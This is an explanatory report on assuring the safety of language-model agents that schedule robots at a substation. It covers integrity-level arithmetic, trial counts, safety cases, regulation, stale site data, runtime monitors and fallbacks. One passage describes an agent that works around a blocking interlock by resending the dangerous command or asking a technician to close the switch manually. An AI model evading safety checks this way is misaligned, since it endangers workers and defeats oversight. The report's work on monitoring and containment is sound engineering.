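IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The measure depends on how many *demands* there are, meaning occasions on which the function has to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Up to that line, engineers use the average probability that the function fails when it has to act. Above it, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands for rare demands, and a poster by the manufacturer Prelectronics adds those for frequent ones:

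| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare demands) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

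At panel 7, the worst mistake is for the two-armed robot to close the earthing switch on live conductors. The safety function is the interlock, which consists of a voltage sensor, a small controller and a lock on the switch. For rare demands, the controls maker Omron explains how to calculate the reliability it needs in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

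probability of failure on demand = h / d

Here h is the accident rate the site can tolerate and d is the rate of demands, in this case commands to close the switch on live conductors. The figures below assume that the site tolerates one accident in 10,000 years and does 40 jobs a day, 250 days a year.

| The agent gives the dangerous command | Demands per year | The interlock may fail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
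| Once in 200,000 jobs | 0.05 | Once in 500 demands | SIL 2 |
| Once in 20,000 jobs | 0.5 | Once in 5,000 demands | SIL 3 |
| Once in 1,000 jobs | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour | SIL 3 |

The last row needs the hourly measure because there are ten demands a year. If an interlock failed unnoticed, the next demand would come within weeks, so the site would have about as many accidents as interlock failures. One failure in 10,000 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

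In that range, a somewhat safer agent does not lower the requirement. Halving the dangerous commands still leaves five demands a year, and an approver who stops eight of the original ten still leaves two. Keeping people away helps more. If a locked gate ensured that somebody was in the bay during only one in 100 such events, the site could tolerate the events 100 times as often, and SIL 1 would be enough for the interlock. But the gate's lock would then be a safety function with its own required reliability, and the damage to the switchgear might still justify a stricter limit.

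Every part of the interlock uses up some of the allowance. The equipment maker Schneider Electric advises engineers in a guide to add the hourly failure rates of all the parts and compare the sum with the limit. With assumed rates of 3, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the sensor, the controller and the lock, the sum is 10⁻⁸, just under the limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If a designer omits the sensor to save money and the controller relies on the language model's output for whether the tester found a voltage, the model becomes part of the safety function. Even one dangerous misreading in 100,000 hours would then be about 900 times the limit.

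These sums cover random hardware failures, such as a contact that welds shut. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start. IEC 61508 therefore also sets rules for how people specify, write and test safety software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. An assessor can't check a language model this way, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody wrote a specification of what it should do in each case.

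### How many clean trials would be enough?

Trials could in principle make up for the missing specification. If a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 26%. The 110 simulated flights in which no drone left DroneServer's permitted zone give a limit of 2.7%, and since the server itself had to block only 62 of the commands, its own limit is 4.7%. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate lies below the upper edge of each SIL band, a tester would need the following:

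| Level | Clean trials (rare demands) | Clean hours (frequent demands) | Time for one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million | 34,200 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740.

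The smallest figure in the table is realistic because inspectors already use a standard close to it. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a plan to use a machine-learning program to look for defects in X-ray images of welds. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence, which is the industry's current standard. By the formula, a program would meet this target if it found all 29 defects in a test.

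For a scheduling agent, though, a trial counts only if it contains a demand. If the agent is supposed to stop when the voltage tester gives no reading, somebody has to arrange 29 different jobs in which the reading is missing, because jobs with a working tester don't show whether the agent would stop. Whoever runs the trials also has to know what counts as a failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, points out that requirements for AI are usually so general that there is often no clear definition of failure.

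A single site cannot collect enough operating hours to show that an agent meets the hourly limits on dangerous failures. A fleet of 100 agents could collect three million hours in 3.4 years, but the test would be valid only if no agent failed dangerously and nobody changed the model during that time. Makers of sensors and locks have an easier task because they can test each part separately, know how it wears, and calculate the failure rate for the whole chain.

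### Why the formula is too kind to a language model

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the system and its conditions stay the same. Repeated prompts break the independence assumption. Suppose a tester runs 30 commands 100 times each and sees no failure. Treated as 3,000 independent trials, this gives a limit of 0.1%. But if the agent tends to do the same thing each time it receives the same command, the test amounts to only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5%. The 110 drone flights have the same weakness because they all used one order, to fly 50 km north.

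Testing assumes that the system stays the same, so it has to start again after each model update. Adelard notes that when engineers correct a fault in ordinary software, they can usually show that the rest still works as before. Changing a model's training data or training process can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change. Even if every job counted as a trial, a substation with 40 jobs a day would need 15 working weeks to collect 2,995 trials, and the supplier might replace the model soon afterwards.

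The same agent can fail more often at one site than at another because conditions differ. Suppose it handles ordinary panels perfectly but plans dangerously in 5% of jobs where a backup generator can feed the panel. At a site where one job in 100 involves such a generator, it plans dangerously in 0.05% of jobs. At a site where 30 in 100 do, the same model plans dangerously in 1.5%, thirty times as often. ONR concluded that moving an AI system to a new use requires a new assessment of its safety case, though general lessons from the first use can make this faster. Conditions at a single site can also change as sensors age or the mix of jobs shifts.

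Some systems attach a confidence figure such as "99% sure" to their output, but Adelard warns engineers not to treat these figures as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations.

### Building the safety case around the model

Since so little can be shown about the model by itself, Adelard advises operators to justify the whole system that contains it, including the equipment and people around it. A safety case can do this with three kinds of claim:

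- *A failure of the AI is tolerable.* If the drone photographs the wrong panel, the technician sends it back. This works only if nobody uses the photograph to decide that a panel is safe to open.
- *The AI could cause harm, but something else prevents it.* The interlock does this when the agent orders the robot to close the earthing switch on live conductors.
- *The AI could cause harm, but using it prevents greater harm.* A robot may make more mistakes at a panel than an electrician would, yet nobody is standing in front of the panel when it does.

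Adelard expects a real safety case to use different claims for different hazards. One claim requires the operator to compare the robot with the alternatives, including the current way of working. Another is that the system is harmless because every possible AI output is safe. A random number generator would be just as harmless under that condition, so the operator also has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment would.

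ONR worked with nuclear companies on draft safety cases for two uses of machine learning, the weld inspection and the handling of radioactive waste. They used a common format in which each *claim* rests on an *argument*, and the argument on *evidence*. Their three main claims were that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in the future. For panel 7, the top claim might be that the risk of injury from closing the earthing switch on live conductors is as low as reasonably practicable. Below it, the outline could look like this:

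| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements for the interlock are complete | Electricians and engineers have worked through every way in which panel 7 can be live, including backup supplies | Circuit diagrams, switching procedures, minutes of the hazard analysis |
| The interlock meets them on the first day | The sensor, controller and lock together stay within 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and none of them takes data from the agent | Makers' failure rates, a wiring inspection, tests that send the closing command while the sensor detects a voltage |
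| It will still meet them in later years | Regular tests find hidden failures, and every change to the model, robots or wiring triggers a review | Test records, a change log, a count of blocked commands |

The site can check the safety case against the agent's behavior by counting the commands the interlock blocks. If the engineers chose a SIL 2 interlock because they expected one dangerous command in 20 years, and it blocks three in the first month, their calculation no longer holds. The site should stop this kind of job until the engineers have redone the calculation.

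ONR suggests starting a new system with stricter controls and relaxing some of them once operating experience justifies it. At first, a site could keep the bay locked and have a person approve every switching step. Relaxing these controls takes longer than managers may expect, because even after 1,000 jobs without a dangerous plan, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Safety evidence is harder to obtain when the operator buys the agent from a supplier. Developers may refuse to share training data or test results that they regard as intellectual property, but ONR still holds the nuclear operator legally accountable. The operator therefore needs staff who understand how the agent can fail, and a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice.

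### Methods from the University of York

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that help engineers write such cases. One of them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers the machine-learning component. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi et al., 2025) presents the method, and ONR used AMLAS as an example in a workshop on how other industries handle machine learning.

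The second method covers the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) is for machines that make decisions without direct human control in changing surroundings. Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote the guidance, describes its eight stages in the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*. The results of these stages combine into a safety case. He argues that the analysis must include the environment and the interactions between everyone and everything acting in it. That matters at a substation, where the drone, the robots, the control room and passing workers can endanger one another even when each behaves correctly. York's more recent BIG Argument, which Lloyd's Register Foundation describes, combines AMLAS and SACE with a third method for ethical questions.

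AMLAS suits the substation system's person-detecting camera program better than its scheduling agent. The camera program has one task, and its developer can collect labelled pictures of workers in helmets, at dusk or half hidden by a transformer. A company that buys access to a general-purpose language model knows neither its training data nor the full range of tasks it can perform. ONR's project covered only models that perform a single task and stop learning before use, and it found their results easier to validate than those of multipurpose generative AI. Assurance of the scheduling agent will therefore depend mostly on a system-level safety case of the kind SACE describes.

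### Which rules apply to which machine

The substation team contains a drone, two ground robots and software that commands all three, and no single rule book covers the combination.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes three cases: using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. The interlock at panel 7 is an example of the second case.

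A successor in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to cover the same three uses. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The British standards body BSI says in a notice that the series will also cover how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

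ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. A certificate for the two-armed robot alone therefore doesn't establish whether it may work on switchgear.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of these cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, either as a separate safety component or inside a machine. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the phrase could mean only systems that keep learning after they enter service, or also the far more common ones that learn once and then stay fixed.

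A manufacturer can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the language model out of safety functions, because then neither category applies. This is usually also the better design. But the chance to avoid both categories gives manufacturers a commercial reason to describe a model's role as harmless, so an inspector should check what the model can actually command.

Lawmakers first planned to apply the AI Act's duties, including those on human oversight, directly to such machines, but the duties will now reach them through the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the amendment in force since 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI. The law firm Freshfields counts this exclusion among the most contentious points of the negotiations. The European Commission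 must write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, and EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on their content. Until the new requirements exist, the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply to machines that contain AI.

European operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that need an individual authorisation. EU Droneport's *SORA 2.5* describes SORA as a way to decide whether a flight's risk is acceptable by identifying the hazards, the measures against them and the evidence the operator must provide. The method rates the danger to people on the ground and the danger of meeting other aircraft, then combines the two into a level from I to VI, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence.

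The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) on 15 September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force alongside it. National authorities manage the change themselves. Norway's, for example, announced in *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) that it would accept new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026. EASA (2025) expects the new version to reduce the evidence needed for most flights within the pilot's sight. SORA focuses on risks to people and aircraft, so the site's own hazard analysis has to cover the risk of a drone falling across a busbar.

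**Nuclear sites.** British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the operator to show how it meets them, so no rule forbids language models or explains how to approve one. ONR found no fundamental reason why the weld inspection and waste projects would be incompatible with the existing rules, but it stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position. According to ONR's summary, the research it commissioned has not yet found a suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, though AI combined with conventional technology could be deployed successfully in a wide range of nuclear applications.

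The waste project is an example of such a combination. A camera program picks out items, currently with a detection rate of about 80%, and a conventional gamma detector then checks how radioactive they are. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place. The companies want to maintain that record while working faster, and nobody expects the camera program to achieve this alone.

Regulators in other countries are at a similar stage. The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators have issued joint principles, which *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* (World Nuclear News) describes as high-level. Participants in an international project have developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, according to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, April 2026), an article about the report on the project's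 first cycle. A safety case for AI that monitors a plant is much easier to make than one for AI that operates its switches.

### Is the model really outside the safety functions?

A model kept outside the safety functions may still create hazards through its plans. At panel 7, the agent decides which robot enters the bay, when to request that the supply be cut, and who brings the tester. Even a perfectly reliable conventional interlock protects only against the dangers that engineers thought of. Suppose the wheeled robot delivers the tester and waits in the bay's only exit while a technician is inside. The conductors are dead, so the interlock has nothing to detect, but the technician would be trapped if a fire broke out.

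Adelard's analysis supports much of this objection. It describes four levels of autonomy: giving information, giving advice, limited control of something like a single valve, and full autonomy, in which the AI plans complex sequences that affect several connected systems. A scheduling agent belongs to the last level. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could list all the sequences such a system might produce, let alone work out which are safe. A monitor could therefore react only after the site had become unsafe. For the same reason, Adelard doubts that anyone could prove that a highly autonomous system is independent of the safety functions around it.

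Complex systems pose a related difficulty even without AI. *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026), from the British safety association SCSC, warns that traditional methods can't adequately analyse such systems, because examining the parts separately does not explain everything the whole system does.

Functional safety, however, already assumes that equipment outside a safety function can be dangerous. A pressure vessel has a relief valve because its ordinary controller can raise the pressure enough to burst the vessel. Engineers count each such rise in pressure as a demand on the valve. They can treat a dangerous command from an agent in the same way, as in the calculation for panel 7. The safety case then has to account for how many demands the agent causes, but it doesn't have to assume that the agent's plans are safe.

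The huge number of possible sequences is also less of an obstacle where the dangerous state is simple to measure. An interlock that reads the voltage at the moment of switching works whatever the agent did in the previous hour. Where the order does matter, a narrow permission can leave few enough sequences to check. If the two-armed robot has three skills and the site has twelve panels, there are 36 possible commands and about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences of ten commands. If the permission covers only panel 7, there are three commands and 59,049 sequences, and a program can test every one in simulation. The people, the other robots and the control room add more possibilities, but the engineers can limit some of those too, for example by locking the gate.

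This reply is convincing for live conductors, excess pressure or a robot too close to a person, because a certified sensor can detect each of them. It is weaker for the blocked exit, which someone has to anticipate first, and for a mix-up between panels 7 and 8. A reader for coded panel plates could detect the mix-up, but it would then be a safety function with its own integrity level.

A scheduling agent also re-plans when the safety layer blocks a command, which a pressure controller doesn't do when the relief valve opens. The agent may send the same dangerous command ten times in a minute, or ask a technician to close the switch with the manual handle, which the electronic lock may not cover. The formula h / d assumes that demands arise independently of the protection, and an agent that works around refusals violates that assumption. A site can reduce the problem by having the safety layer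 end the job after the first blocked command and by fitting a mechanical lock to the manual handle.

Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. It expects fully autonomous AI to remain confined, for now, to uses without safety significance or to places where external limits bound everything it can do. A substation can apply this to each step of a job. The agent can schedule the thermal image freely inside a geofence. It can command the earthing switch if a certified interlock reads the voltage and a certified reader confirms the panel's identity. Without such a reader, the agent should only propose the switching step, and a technician should read the plate on the panel before giving the command.

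## What happens when the agent's picture of the site is wrong

The scheduling agent, the plan checker and an approver at a screen usually rely on the same site model, so one wrong entry can mislead all three. If it does, the plan passes both the check and the approval, which make it look safer than it is. A technician who reads the plate on panel 7 gets the number from the panel itself, not from the model. The model can be wrong because of an outdated map, a faulty sensor, a misrecognised object or a fact that has since changed.

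### Four errors at panel 7

Lee and colleagues' planner works from a map that the researchers scanned in advance, which is adequate as long as the building doesn't change. Suppose contractors moved the supply of panel 7 from breaker 12 to breaker 14 in the spring and nobody updated the site model. The agent asks the control room to open breaker 12. The plan cuts the supply, tests the conductors and only then earths them, so it satisfies the plan checker's rules. An engineer checks the request against the same outdated diagram and approves it. Panel 7 stays live and some other equipment loses power. The voltage test reveals the mistake before the robot touches the switch, because the plan happens to measure the condition that was wrong on the map.

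A faulty sensor removes that protection. If a voltage tester has a broken lead, it reads zero even on a live circuit, and the site model then holds a recent, precise reading that is false. Electricians try the tester on a known live source before the measurement and again afterwards, because a lead can break during the job. A plan checker can require both trials.

Cameras cause a different problem. Suppose a technician is crouching behind the open door of panel 7 and the drone's image software labels the shape as a tool trolley. The site model records that nobody is near, although the camera has only failed to detect anybody. If there was a 10% chance that somebody was in the bay and the camera misses 20% of people, the chance that somebody is there after a "clear" report is

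(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

assuming that the camera never reports a person in an empty bay. A second look would cut this to about 0.4% if the two looks failed independently. From the same position it might not help at all, because the same door hides the same technician.

An entry that was correct when the robot wrote it can also become false before the robot uses it. If a backup generator starts after the voltage test and sends no signal, the entry "panel 7: dead" remains, and the plan checker never applies its rule about restored supplies.

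### The moisture sensor in the timber dryer

A drifting sensor is harder to detect than a broken lead because it keeps returning believable values. A trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, suggests that language-model agents are poor at noticing such drift. According to the Swedish trade site etn.se, AI agents monitored a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the tested models identified the fault and no alarm went off, although the wrong readings led to damaged timber in the simulation.

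The preset limits did not protect the timber either. A temperature limit can stop an agent from overheating a dryer, but it cannot detect that a temperature within the normal range has been wrong for this load for several hours.

It is hard to say how much the trial shows about the models, because the etn.se article does not give the number of models or runs. It also does not state whether the agents had a second measurement, such as the weight of the timber, to compare with the first. If the faulty sensor was their only source, a person at the same screen would probably have missed the drift too. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, stresses that an agent is only as good as the information its tools provide.

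RISE is working on ways to add descriptions to industrial data, including what a sensor measures, where it is, which unit it uses and which values are plausible in that process. A reading of 50 degrees may be normal in a timber dryer but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. According to the funding agency Vinnova's project page, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, the work is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT that runs until April 2029.

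Such descriptions would catch crude errors, like the autopilot that reported its battery as a percentage when the software expected a fraction. They are less useful against drift. Suppose a transformer stays at 60 °C while the reading from its temperature sensor drifts down by 0.1 °C an hour. An alarm for values below 20 °C would go off after 400 hours, while an alarm for a 3 °C difference from a second, healthy sensor would go off after 30 hours.

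This comparison needs no language model, but it has weaknesses. Two sensors of the same make in the same heat may drift together, and when two sensors disagree, the difference alone does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor can settle that by majority. Both readings may also be right, because one part of the transformer really is cooler. Mid Sweden University's *Degree project at Valmet connects AI to real industry challenges* (2026) describes a student project that aims to distinguish a single faulty sensor from a fault in the process.

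### Missions that never finish

Inspection has no natural end, because a panel that was cool yesterday may run hot today. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how scheduling agents deteriorate on such missions. Many agents receive the full record of earlier messages with every call, so the prompt grows and fills with descriptions of conditions that no longer hold. The model also reasons worse as the number of robots and targets grows. Once the robots have covered the whole area, the model stops sending them to look again. In the runs with an older planner called CoMuRoS, the model repeatedly wrote that no exploration was needed because the robots had already observed every region once.

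The researchers tested remedies in a simulated city of 100 regions, each 250 m square. Fire spreads from two of the regions, and 14 groups of one to four people appear over time and move along the streets. Drones search for the groups, and robots must escort them to a safe zone. Each run covers about 14 hours of mission time.

Before each call to the model, the software writes a new summary from the current map, the robots' positions and tasks, and any recent failures. It sends the model no old messages. Mendoza and colleagues call this summary Markovian, meaning that the next decision depends only on the present state. The summary also gives the average age of the observations and the regions the team has neglected longest. The software calls the model again when a task fails, when all robots have finished, or when the map changes in a way the user has declared relevant, such as when new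 people appear.

The model can hand some of the drones over to a conventional search program, which keeps choosing regions to visit according to their importance. For the ground robots, the model writes the tasks and a solver assigns them, as in older task-allocation systems. The solver minimises the total time that the robots need to reach and complete their tasks along streets that the map shows as open. If the map shows a burning street as open, the solver treats it as usable, so its assignment may not be the best one for the actual city. Before assignment, a program checks that every region in the plan exists on the map, but this check cannot detect that the map is out of date.

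The table compares the complete system with two versions that each lack one remedy, and with two older planners. SPINE-HT is the planner from *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments*. All versions used Claude Sonnet 5.0. The times, converted here from simulation steps, are averages over the people the robots rescued.

| Version | People rescued | Time to rescue | Calls to the model | Tokens (millions) |
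|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 98.1% | 2.8 h | 32 | 0.41 |
| Full message history instead of a summary | 83.1% | 2.9 h | 26 | 1.16 |
| No search program, so the model plans the search itself | 93.1% | 2.3 h | 62 | 0.89 |
| SPINE-HT | 89% | 3.0 h | 34 | 2.40 |
| CoMuRoS | 32.5% | 2.5 h | 14 | 0.45 |

Replacing the history with a summary had a large effect. The version with the full history had more information but rescued fewer people, which supports the idea that old descriptions distract the model. But that version also did worse than SPINE-HT, which also sends the full history and has neither the search program nor the calls triggered by map changes. If each remedy helped by itself, that version would have done better than SPINE-HT. The remedies may depend on one another, or five runs per version may be too few to measure their separate effects. With about 35 people in each run,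 the difference between 98% and 89% is about three people.

The older planners may also perform better than these results suggest. Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt the planners' main mechanisms in their own simulator instead of running the original code, and they left out some of CoMuRoS's features. The study used no real robots.

One pair of runs shows why the age of the data matters. In the run without this information, the summary reported no unobserved regions, the model released drones from the search for other work, and the team never found the last group of people. In the other run, the input showed that the oldest observation was 202 steps old, more than five and a half hours. The model put all three drones back on the search, and they found the group.

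Calling the model at fixed intervals used the fewest tokens, 0.14 million, and rescued only slightly fewer people. However, with ten calls in 14 hours, people waited an average of 3.8 hours for rescue. A substation could accept a timetable like this for routine photographs, but a restored supply has to trigger a new plan at once.

The simulation also contains an error that the remedies can make worse. When a drone misses somebody, the map shows the region as clear and recently checked. The search program then gives the region a lower value and visits it less often, which delays the correction. In one run, the model cancelled an escort because both regions where drones had reported people now appeared clear. It ordered a search around each region, which was sensible because the people might have moved or a robot might have missed them.

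Applying the method to panel 7 would require two changes. First, every fact needs its own observation time, because a photograph of the bay taken at 14:09 doesn't show the voltage. The map in the simulation stores only one time for each region. Second, the summary must keep any history that a safety rule depends on, such as whether the plan checker's state machine for panel 7 is "locked" or "released".

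### Monitoring what the cameras report

A summary with dates on every entry still depends on the software that interprets the images. A runtime monitor can check some of that software's interpretations during the job. Ordinary monitors evaluate rules about measured quantities such as position, speed or force. For a rule about whether a gripper is holding something, engineers have to train a separate recognition program, which makes its own mistakes, and retrain it for each rule about a new condition.

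Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose comparing images directly. A neural network that has already learned from a large number of images turns each new image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar scenes lie close together. The engineer supplies reference images of a condition, and the monitor calculates how far the current image *z* is from the nearest reference image *g*:

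δ(*z*) = min d(*z*, *g*)

The condition counts as true if δ(*z*) is at most a threshold ε. The monitor can combine such conditions using temporal logic operators, such as "always" and "until".

In the paper's example, a gripper must never grasp an object, and the reference images show the object free. The monitor raises an alert when the distance exceeds a threshold of 0.409. Over four images, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth image triggers the alert, and it shows that the gripper has grasped the object. The margin below the threshold shrinks from 0.082 to 0.006 over the first three images, which could give an operator some warning.

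Kapoor and colleagues call a monitor semantically correct if it always gives the same verdict as a monitor that knows the true state of the world. They report strong agreement between the two in simulated tasks, but these tests don't prove that the monitor is semantically correct. Because the logic makes no mistakes, any disagreement must come from comparing images. Small errors add up under an "always" rule. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of images and these errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 images without a false alarm.

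A method called *conformal prediction* can give the threshold a statistical guarantee. In its usual form, an engineer who wants to detect people in the bay collects 99 images that contain a person and does not use them to develop the monitor. The engineer then sorts them by distance from the reference images and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest distance. A new image of a person will fall within the threshold at least 95% of the time.

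This guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same conditions as the 99, a requirement statisticians call exchangeability. Images from dry summer days provide no guarantee for images taken in fog. The 95% is also an average over images, so the monitor may miss a worker in unusual clothing in every image of a job. Even if the guarantee held at the site, a 5% miss rate would correspond only to SIL 1, the weakest integrity level, and an assessor would still have to examine the software.

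At panel 7, a monitor of this kind could check whether the door is open, what position the switch is in, or whether the robot is still holding the probe. It cannot check whether the conductors are live, which is the most important condition, because live and dead conductors look the same in a photograph.

### How long "dead" and "nobody near" stay true

If a condition ends at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that it has ended since an observation of age *a* is 1 − e^(−λ*a*). For small values this is close to λ*a*. A site that tolerates a chance *p* can therefore set the maximum age at about

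A = p / λ

The rates and tolerances in this table are assumptions:

| Fact | How often it becomes false | Tolerated chance | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person near panel 7 | Twice an hour | 1 in 100 | 18 seconds |
| Panel 7 verified dead, no locks on the switches | Once a year, without a signal | 1 in 100,000 | 5 minutes |
| Panel 7 verified dead, switches locked | Once in 100 years | 1 in 100,000 | 9 hours |

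Now suppose that the two-armed robot needs a special gripper for the earthing switch, that the wheeled robot takes 12 minutes to fetch it, and that nobody has locked the switches. The agent could order the tasks in either of these ways:

| Time | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The drone looks over the bay and finds nobody | The wheeled robot leaves to fetch the gripper |
| 14:02 | The two-armed robot finds no voltage | |
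| 14:03 | The wheeled robot leaves to fetch the gripper | |
| 14:12 | | The gripper arrives |
| 14:13 | | The two-armed robot finds no voltage |
| 14:15 | The two-armed robot closes the earthing switch | A fixed sensor finds nobody in the bay, and five seconds later the robot closes the switch |

The first plan satisfies every rule about order. But by 14:15 the voltage test is 13 minutes old and the inspection of the bay is 15 minutes old, and at two visits an hour there is a 39% chance that somebody has walked in since. A checker with the age limits rejects this plan. To meet the limits, the revised plan puts the preparation before the voltage test and replaces the drone with a sensor that stays in the bay. The test is then two minutes old and the inspection five seconds old, and the job still finishes at 14:15.

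A plan checker can only use expected times, so a runtime monitor has to check the limits again using the actual times. If the gripper is hard to fit and the robot is not ready until 14:19, the test has expired and the robot must repeat it. A repeat can also fail, as one voltage measurement in ten did in the mock-up power plant. If fitting the gripper always took longer than five minutes, no plan could pass, and the agent might keep testing and refitting until the robot's battery ran out. The site would then need locks on the switches or a permanently fitted voltage sensor.

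Eighteen seconds is also a lenient limit when people could be in the bay. If the site tolerated only a one in 1,000 chance that somebody had entered since the last check, the limit would be 1.8 seconds, and the site would need a sensor that monitors the bay continuously and can stop the robot. A locked gate helps more, because if it let somebody in only once in 1,000 hours, a check could be 36 seconds old even at a tolerance of one in 100,000.

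A reading's age has to be counted from the moment the instrument took it. If a drone loses its link for ten minutes and then sends its images, a site model that dates them on arrival will record them as new. The clocks also have to agree, since a ten-second difference uses up more than half of the 18 seconds. Ordinary software should do this arithmetic, because the language models in the DroneServer trials judged a ten-second hover so badly.

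An age limit offers no protection against a broken or drifting sensor, which delivers a fresh wrong value every time.

### Which view wrong data hurts most

Errors in the site model affect plan checking most, because the check takes place before the job starts, when the facts have the longest time to go out of date before they are used, and because a single plan may depend on many of them. If 3% of the entries in a site model are wrong and a plan relies on ten, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. The proof that the plan obeys the rules is still valid, but it applies to the modelled site and not the real one. Engineers can reduce the problem by writing rules that require a fresh measurement just before a dangerous step. The safety claim then rests largely on the sensor and the runtime monitor, and the checker only confirms that the plan includes the measurement.

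An approver at a screen can also be misled by a wrong picture of the site, although a person can walk to the panel and look. Some limits enforced below the language model depend on that picture too, such as a geofence drawn around last year's equipment, but an interlock with its own voltage sensor does not. Certification works best for faulty sensors, because engineers already account for sensor failure rates and schedule regular tests. It works less well for outdated maps, since a hazard analysis based on an old circuit diagram will miss a backup generator installed since.

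The case for more capable models is the hardest to judge. A more capable model might notice that a supposedly de-energized panel has stayed warm for hours, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. The RISE trial is weak evidence against this, because it is still unclear what information the agents could have compared.

A better trial would put all four kinds of error into a mock-up substation and give the same data, including readings from a second sensor, to an agent, a plan checker, a human approver and a conventional fault detector. The researchers would record how many errors each one found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. The agent would be worth having as an extra check if it found contradictions that the fault detector missed. If the fault detector found as many as the agent did, the site could use the detector instead.

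As a simpler first measurement, an operator can walk round the site, check 200 random entries from the site model and count how many are wrong. Repeating the walk a month later would show how quickly each kind of entry goes out of date, and the operator could then base the age limits on measured rates instead of assumed ones.

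## Which fallback is safe when the agent or the link fails

Even if an agent has accurate information about the site, its software can crash, it can lose its connection, or it can take too long to answer, so the robots need a fallback that doesn't depend on it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four fallbacks in a fixed order: stop, back up to an earlier safe position, plan again, and ask a person to take over. The scheme assumes that a safe stop is always available.

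Stopping is not a safe fallback for many machines. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that a vessel cannot always stop and wait for a person, and that stopping can add to the danger.

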